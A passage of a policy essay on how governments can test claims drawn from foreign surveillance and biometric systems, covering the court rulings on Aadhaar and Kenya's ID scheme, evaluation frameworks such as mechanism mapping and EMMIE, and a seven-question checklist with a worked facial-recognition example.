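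He described one of the problems with software that detects people who enrol twice. If it requires a very close match, someone whose fingerprints have changed with age can enrol again as a new person. If it accepts a looser match, it turns away some genuine newcomers as duplicates. This foreign example is much more useful than "India had trouble with this" because it identifies the shared feature that would cause the trouble.

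Venkatanarayanan was not neutral, but he gave his evidence in court. He told LiveLaw that the Indian judges had decided the Aadhaar case from written statements without questioning any experts, and had accepted an unsworn slide presentation by the head of the Aadhaar authority.

*High Court of Kenya suspends implementation of biometric ID system* (Cullen, 2020) reports that the Kenyan judges halted the scheme until the country had an adequate legal framework for it. They also found that collecting DNA and location coordinates was intrusive and unnecessary, according to Kenya Law (2021), the official law reporter. By making the halt conditional, the court implied that better rules could make the scheme acceptable, whereas Venkatanarayanan had said that the risks to national security would be impossible to mitigate.

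Privacy International, whose researcher gave evidence for the Nubian Rights Forum, thought Kenya's judges had improved on India's. The Indian court had only urged the government to pass a data protection law, while the Kenyan court made safeguards a condition of going ahead. But the Kenyan government launched identity cards anyway in late 2020. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *How the Kenyan High Court (temporarily) struck down the national digital ID*, the court reversed that decision in 2021 and ordered the government to carry out a data protection impact assessment first.

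Courts have the strongest powers of these bodies, but they act only when somebody sues, and they decide whether a system is lawful rather than whether it works. They can also rule late, as in Kenya, where the government already held data on 36 million people when the judges ruled.

### Three published methods

Officials who want to check a foreign example themselves can use existing methods. Richard Rose expanded his idea of lesson-drawing into ten steps in his 2005 book *Learning from Comparative Public Policy*:

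1. Learn what a programme is and what counts as a lesson.
2. Get policymakers' attention.
3. Decide where to look for examples.
4. Go and see the programme.
5. Write a general model of how it works.
6. Design a version that fits your own country.
7. Decide whether the government should adopt it.
8. Decide whether the government could apply it.
9. Simplify it.
10. Evaluate it before adoption and as it develops.

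Rose's step 5 is especially useful because an official who has to write down how London's system leads to an arrest will notice that it depends on the officers standing beside the van. Rose also separates whether a country should adopt a system from whether it could, two questions that a minister who cites a working system tends to confuse.

Martin Williams, who studies public administration, proposed "mechanism mapping" in his 2020 article *External Validity and Policy Adaptation*. Officials list each step by which a policy is supposed to produce its result, what must be true for that step to happen, and what is actually true in the adopting country. A mismatch shows them where the policy could fail and which part to change. Williams also describes a trade-off between strong foreign evidence, which favors copying a policy closely, and good knowledge of local conditions, which favors adapting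 it or designing something new.

Shane Johnson, Nick Tilley and Kate Bowers published EMMIE, a scheme for rating research on crime prevention, in 2015. They thought reviews had concentrated too much on average effects. The letters stand for effect (did crime change?), mechanism (how?), moderators (where and for whom does it work better or worse?), implementation (what did it take to run?) and economics (what did it cost, and was it worth it?). The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, uses EMMIE to summarise evidence for officers.

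Each method has a gap. EMMIE rates research that already exists, so it does not examine the adopting country. Mechanism mapping, even when done carefully, does not check whether the original result was real. Rose asks whether a government should adopt a programme, but offers no test for a measure that restricts people's rights. The courts supply one by asking whether a less intrusive measure would have worked.

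### Seven questions

Together, the methods and the rulings suggest a short list that an official could work through in order:

1. What exactly does the origin country do, with which software and for what purpose?
2. What changed, compared with similar places or days without the system?
3. By what steps does the system produce that result, and would each step work here?
4. What does it cost in money, staff time and mistakes?
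5. Does our law allow it, and would something less intrusive achieve nearly as much?
6. Who refused it, or tried it and stopped, and why?
7. What result would make us stop, and who outside the department will check?

A hypothetical policymaker argues, "Country A uses live facial recognition, arrests rose, so we should use it." This doesn't fully answer question 1, but a few phone calls could fix that. It fails question 2 because arrests might have risen without it.

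Suppose annual arrests rose from 1,000 to 1,200 in the districts with cameras, and from 1,000 to 1,150 in similar districts without them. The cameras would then account for about 50 extra arrests, not 200. If Country A also sent more officers to the camera districts, even those 50 might be due to the officers. To test the claim, Country A could randomly choose which days to use the cameras, as the British breast-screening trial does with its AI, keep staffing the same on days with and without them, and record how many arrests led to charges.

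Suppose it does this and finds that the 50 extra arrests are real. Question 3 then needs a mechanism map, again with invented figures:

| Step | Country A | Adopting country | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police have a usable photograph | For 90% of wanted people | For 30% | Collect better images first |
| Software recognises the face | Tested on local streets | Not tested | Test with local volunteers |
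| An officer reaches the person | Officers wait beside the camera | Nearest patrol is ten minutes away | Use vans instead of fixed cameras |
| The arrest leads to a charge | 60% of the time | 30% of the time | Find out why before buying |

In Country A, 50 extra arrests produce 30 charges. With a third as many usable photographs, the adopting country might expect about 17 extra arrests and five charges, and poor lighting or distant patrols could lower both numbers further. If the system costs $1 million a year in both countries, each charge costs about $33,000 in Country A and $200,000 in the adopting country. These figures answer most of question 4, though the official should add the cost of wrongful stops.

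To answer question 5, the official could compare the cameras with spending the $1 million on officers who look for wanted people at their last known addresses. If domestic law forbids the system, foreign results cannot justify deploying it, and the government would have to persuade parliament to change the law. Answering questions 6 and 7 requires a list of refusals and a written commitment, and the original claim includes neither.

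### Is there time for all this?

A full comparison can take years, but most claims don't need one. An official can answer questions 1 and 6 with a few emails, and can stop at the first question a claim fails and ask for better evidence. Ireland's parliamentary library analysed a whole bill in a few days. The effort should depend on how intrusive the system is and how hard it would be to remove.

Officials may also say that an emergency leaves no time to check, and a proper check should ask whether the matter is as urgent as they say. Jamaica's attorney general presented the identity law as urgent, but Sykes pointed out that the government had not brought it into force more than a year after it passed, and had no date for doing so.

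In a real emergency, a government can deploy a system first and set an expiry date, so that the system's supporters have to produce evidence before anyone renews it. Expiry dates work only if governments respect them. France's law for the 2024 Olympics let police test software that looks for unusual events in camera footage, with the trial due to end in March 2025. An official evaluation found uneven results, but parliament voted that month to extend the trial. The Constitutional Council blocked the extension because it was unrelated to the rest of the bill, not because of the results.

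Refusing foreign evidence can also do harm. Some of the 8,251 links in the British DNA figures probably helped to solve serious crimes, and delaying useful breast-screening software may lead to deaths. A proper check should estimate the harm from waiting as well as the harm from adopting. It should also identify which mistakes a government can undo. Police can install cameras a year later than planned, but Chandrachud warned that a biometric identity system, once compromised, is compromised forever. By the same reasoning, the risk of missing cancers is a strong argument against delay.

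A pilot can answer question 3 better than any foreign study, and it can also answer question 2 if it includes a comparison. But a police force may choose its best sites, or let the vendor's engineers run the equipment, and get results it can't repeat elsewhere. It may also use the word "pilot" to excuse missing safeguards, as South Wales Police tried to do in the *Bridges* case. A useful pilot has an end date, a target that police set in advance and a contract that lets them withdraw.

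Published comparisons would save every government from starting again, but few governments make comparison easy. Das and Guha cite a survey in which 35 of 36 countries used AI in at least one area of government, but only three had a compulsory register of uses and ten had an optional one. Of the 16 registers and inventories they compared, two had a field for independent evaluation, two for the legal basis and one for how to appeal. Many entries were also incomplete. Agencies filled in an average of only 55% of the fields in the American inventory, which asked for the most information.

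An official abroad can therefore find out what a system is called and who runs it, but seldom whether it worked or was lawful. Governments could add three fields: the measured result and what they compared it with, the legal basis, and, for retired systems, why they retired them.
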